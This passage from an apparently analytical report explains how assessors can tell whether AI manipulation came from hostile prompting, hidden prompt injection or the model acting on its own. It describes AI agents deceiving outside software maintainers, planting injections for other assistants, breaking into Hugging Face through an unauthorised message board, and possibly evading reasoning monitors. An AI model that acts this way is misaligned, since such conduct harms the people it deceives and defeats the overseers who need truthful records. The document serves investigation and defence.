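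Cases are harder to judge when the operator's instructions don't mention manipulation. AISI had not told its agents to avoid social engineering, and explained afterwards that it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. Many operators presumably also assume that they don't. Employers don't usually tell a human assistant not to blackmail people, and few would take that omission as permission.

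A written prohibition can also wrongly seem to clear an operator of responsibility. In the Old Bailey experiments, the reward for changing the juror's mind soon outweighed the instructions against misleading tactics. A company could sincerely forbid deception in its prompt and still encourage it in training, so the assessor has to compare the prompt's rules with the behavior that training rewards.

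### Hidden instructions

Prompt injection can make hostile prompting look like autonomous subversion, because the user's conversation may contain no trace of the attack. An assessor therefore needs to see everything the system read, including web pages, emails, tool outputs, stored memory and messages from other agents.

Suppose an assistant reads a web page and then tells a woman that her bank needs her password. A week later, an investigator visits the page and finds an ordinary article. An attacker may have removed hidden text from the page, or shown it only to AI systems. The investigator can't rule out either possibility without a saved copy of what the assistant received.

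An assistant may ignore a hidden instruction, so finding one doesn't show that it caused the assistant's behavior. The instruction should ask for something close to what the assistant did, and the assistant must have read it first. The best test is to run the task many times with the instruction and many times without it. If the assistant asks for a password, for example, only when the instruction is present, the instruction caused the request. If it asks about equally often without the instruction, the investigator has probably found a failed attack and a separate fault in the assistant.

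Cisco no longer treats prompt injection and jailbreaking, in which a prompt gets a model to break its rules, as separate top-level categories, because the techniques overlap and researchers often disagreed about which of the two an attack was. It still records the source of the input at a lower level. The source is more useful for attribution than the category, since the user is often the attacker in a jailbreak but may be the victim of an injection.

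An instruction may also come from another AI system, like those that AISI's agent planted for maintainers' coding assistants. If one of those assistants had obeyed and deceived its user, an assessor who looked only at the assistant would have found a prompt injection and called it hostile prompting. But no person was hostile, and the agent had written the injection without being told to. Assessors have to keep tracing the instruction back until they reach either a person's decision or a system that acted without one.

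### Changing the prompt, and changing the model

If investigators have access to the model, they can rerun the case with one thing changed, such as an instruction removed. If the behaviour then disappears, it depended on that instruction. The behaviour is more likely to come from the model itself if it continues under many ordinary prompts.

Models vary from run to run, so a few reruns can easily miss something. Suppose that a model manipulates people in 5% of runs under an innocent prompt. The chance of seeing no manipulation in 20 independent runs is

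0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, or 36%.

If a model subverts its instructions in 5% of runs without the original prompt, an investigator would need 59 such runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the subversion at least once. Twenty clean runs without the prompt would therefore be poor grounds for blaming it.

Reruns can also differ from the original in unintended ways. The tools may be simulations, the company may have updated the model, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. Rewording an instruction can change its tone as well as its meaning. If a rerun starts in the middle of a task, the model also continues from its own earlier decisions. Mythos 5 was much easier to deflect with a thought about possible harm at the start of its attack than with evidence later on.

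It is just as useful to run the same prompt on different models. In AISI's 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. The instructions alone can't explain this gap. Some of it may reflect how readily each model suspected a test, which is also a difference between the models.

### What recorded reasoning can prove

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning can be the most direct evidence of a plan. Mythos 5's reasoning about making its second account look independent is hard to explain as an innocent mistake. Reasoning can also point to the source of a plan, for example when it includes a line from the system prompt or a web page.

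A model may give a reason that didn't drive its answer, or leave out the real one. An investigator who accepted everything in Mythos 5's record would have accepted both its plan to deceive and its excuse that the maintainers were only characters in an exercise. The plan is better evidence than the excuse because it matches what the agent then did.

The records may be unreliable. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broke into part of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face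 incident*, 7% of the transcripts the team examined were spoofed. It is therefore safer to check a transcript against other evidence, such as network logs and the changes an agent made to files.

Autonomous subversion could become harder to detect as models become more capable. The middle tier of OpenAI's scale for loss of control describes a model that can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. In the top tier, monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out evasion. Anthropic warns in its policy that once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, assessors should consider that the systems may have manipulated much of the key evidence. A clean record would then be weaker evidence of innocence for a very capable model than for a less capable one.

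### A worked example

The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues show how much an assessor can learn by comparing prompts. In conversations about policy, Gemini used at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of its replies when the prompt asked for such cues, and in 8.8% when the prompt gave it only a covert goal. The difference is

30.3 − 8.8 = 21.5 percentage points.

About 71% of the first figure (21.5/30.3) therefore depends on the explicit instruction. This average can't show whether a particular appeal to fear would have appeared without that instruction.

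The goal-only prompt also included an instruction not to deceive people, so some of the 21.5 points may come from that instruction rather than from the request for manipulative cues. Separating the two effects would require a prompt that included the covert goal but no instructions about manipulation or honesty.

The researchers supplied the covert goal, so even the remaining 8.8% is not autonomous subversion. Isolating unprompted manipulation requires another condition, in which the same model discusses the same policies with similar people without being given a side to promote.

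| Covert goal | Instruction about manipulation | Replies with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Use manipulative cues | 30.3% |
| Yes | Do not deceive | 8.8% |
| Yes | None | Not tested |
| No | None | Not tested |

Suppose, for illustration, that the third condition produced cues in 12% of replies and the fourth in 3%. The request for cues would then account for 18.3 of the original 30.3 percentage points, and the covert goal for another 9. The remaining 3 would have appeared without either.

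Even those 3 points would be an upper limit on unprompted manipulation, because the automated judge might have labelled some fair warnings as appeals to fear. Someone would have to read the replies to check the labels and see whether the replies pushed people in a consistent direction. A model that exaggerates the dangers of both crime and surveillance may just write badly, but there would be more reason to suspect a goal if it exaggerated only the dangers of restricting AI.

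The split also applies only to the conversations that produced it. With simulated participants, the explicit instruction accounted for a similar share, about 65%, but the manipulation rate without that instruction was 22.3%. An assessor therefore can't treat 8.8% as Gemini's fixed rate of manipulation under a covert goal.

### Four cases

The table applies the six questions to a fraudster's chatbot, a companion app that discourages people from leaving, an assistant taken over by hidden text, and AISI's agent. The entries for the fraudster's chatbot and the hijacked assistant are what an assessor would expect to find in a simple version of each case.

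| Question | Fraudster's chatbot | Companion app | Hijacked assistant | AISI's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | The fraudster | Probably the company, if it wanted longer conversations | The attacker | AISI set the challenge; the agent decided to win over the maintainer |
| Who chose the means? | The fraudster in outline, the chatbot in detail | Unknown outside the company | The attacker, at least in outline | The agent |
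| Had anyone forbidden them? | The developer, but not the fraudster | Unknown outside the company | Perhaps nobody in so many words | Nobody had expressly ruled out deceiving people |
| Were there hidden instructions? | None needed | None known | Yes | None known from a person |
| Does it recur when the prompt changes? | It should largely stop without the fraudster's orders | The company could test this | It should stop without the hidden text | A direct order usually stopped it; facts about the maintainer did not |
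| What does the reasoning show? | Probably the fraudster's plan | Outsiders can't see it | Perhaps the hidden instruction | A plan to make a false endorsement look independent |
| Likely cause | Hostile prompting | Undecided | Hostile prompting | Autonomous subversion |

The fraudster's case is harder to classify if the chatbot goes beyond the plan, for example by telling the widower that his daughter wants his money. The fraud as a whole is still hostile prompting, because the fraudster wanted the widower deceived and would probably welcome the help. But if the same model also turned customers against their families when an honest bank used it, that would be evidence of a fault in the model.

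To assess the companion app, an assessor would need evidence from inside the company. A system prompt telling the app to sound hurt would show that the company had asked for the manipulation. If the prompt asked only for friendly conversation, the assessor would want to know whether the company had trained the app on replies that kept people talking, and whether anyone had read those replies. If the company later discovers the guilt-inducing farewells, sees that they lengthen conversations and keeps them, it has adopted the tactic, even if the tactic began as an accident. Under CSET's categories, the case would then change from unintentional harm to harm by design.

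A saved copy of the hidden text would show that a person gave the hijacked assistant its order. The assistant's developer may still bear some responsibility for a system that can't tell a user's request from a sentence on a stranger's website. But this security weakness is no reason to think the assistant has goals of its own.

AISI's case is the most open to argument. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, AISI called the attacks "unprompted", but in its own summary AISI says more carefully that the behaviour appeared "without specific prompting". The case meets the definition of autonomous subversion because people supplied the goal but not the target or the deception. A sceptic could object that AISI had asked for hacking, and that this included deception because hackers routinely deceive people. The objection would be persuasive if the agent had deceived a character inside the simulated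 network. It is much weaker for an attack on an unrelated project, since AISI had asked the agents only to break into the simulated network.

### Why causes are often mixed

Manipulation by an AI system usually requires a reason to influence someone and a model that will act on it. Often a person supplies the reason, and the model acts on it because of how it was trained. The law usually treats something as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it, and both the person's instructions and the model's training can meet that test. For example, a fraud carried out through a model would not have occurred without the fraudster's instructions, and might not have occurred if the model had refused them.

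An assessor can't always divide the cause of a case between the prompt and the model in shares that add up to 100%. In AISI's simulations, adding a sentence about scope to the prompt cut GPT-6 Astra's rate of attempted attacks in ten scenarios from 52% to about 8%. GPT-5.5 made no such attempts in the full set of 100 scenarios, even without that sentence. The attacks depended on the combination of loose instructions and a particular model, so the fact that changing one removed most of them doesn't show that the other was irrelevant.

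Responsibility also falls on more than two parties. A developer trains the model, an operator chooses its goal and tools, a user gives it a task, and an outsider may plant text for it to read. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes a wide spectrum between risks from humans and risks from AI, depending on how much autonomy the system has. As people give agents longer tasks and vaguer instructions, more cases will fall in the middle of that spectrum. An agent told to "increase our sales this year" has to decide far more for itself than one told to "write this customer an email".

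Assessors can handle mixed cases by recording the answers separately. For AISI's agent, an entry such as "goal set by the tester, means chosen by the agent, no express prohibition" is more informative than either label. It also lets someone who uses a different definition reclassify the case later.

### What the answer changes

Intentional and unintentional harm need different remedies. For intentional harm, Chin lists measures such as checking customers' identities and detecting and disrupting malicious use. For unintentional harm, the measures include better accountability and investigating why a system failed. AISI took the second approach after its own incident, deciding to restrict internet access, monitor tests as they run and check that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

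The wrong diagnosis can leave the danger in place. If Anthropic had treated AISI's case as ordinary misuse, the standard remedy would have been to ban the customer, AISI, and Mythos 5 would have behaved the same way for the next customer. Retraining a commercial model to have better values would do little to stop a fraudster who can switch to an open model and remove its safeguards.

Remedies for misuse also have drawbacks that are justified only where misuse is the problem. CSET points out that a model often lacks the context to recognise malicious intent, so a safeguard that stops it writing fraudulent emails may also stop it writing honest ones. Restricting every customer's emails would be a poor response to an agent that deceives strangers during technical work. Limiting that agent's access, or requiring a person to approve its messages, would address the danger more directly.

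Cause also matters for liability, because a court can order a person or company to pay but not a model. In a simple case of misuse, the user is the obvious defendant. CSET assigns harm by design to the developer. If nobody intended the manipulation, the dispute is more likely to be about whether the developer or operator took reasonable care. That depends partly on what they could have foreseen, and since AISI's disclosure it has been harder to argue that nobody could expect an agent to deceive a stranger.

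An operator accused of fraud has reason to say that the chatbot acted by itself, and a developer has reason to blame the operator's prompt. Each may hold the records that would prove the other right. Outside investigators such as METR can reduce this problem, but only if the company gives them access. Even then, METR's report on the OpenAI agents had to state what OpenAI had redacted.

A victim might object that the cause doesn't matter. The widower has lost the same savings whether a criminal wrote the prompt or the chatbot invented the scheme, and he needed protection either way. Many protections work even when nobody knows the cause. A bank can delay a large transfer, and a software project can require someone to test new code. The people who stopped AISI's agent did not need to know who or what was behind the accounts. Google cites society's ability to defend itself as one reason not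 to recommend stricter security for highly manipulative models.

The objection is right that nobody should wait for an analysis of system prompts before freezing a payment, correcting a lie or warning others who may have received the same messages. It is also a good argument for laws based on the effect on the person as well as the aim, as Article 5 is. But victims' defences depend on someone noticing the manipulation in time, and a lonely man who trusts his correspondent is less likely to notice than a programmer reviewing a stranger's code. Protecting the next person requires stopping the messages at their source, which could be a criminal's account, a company's training method, a web page or the model itself.
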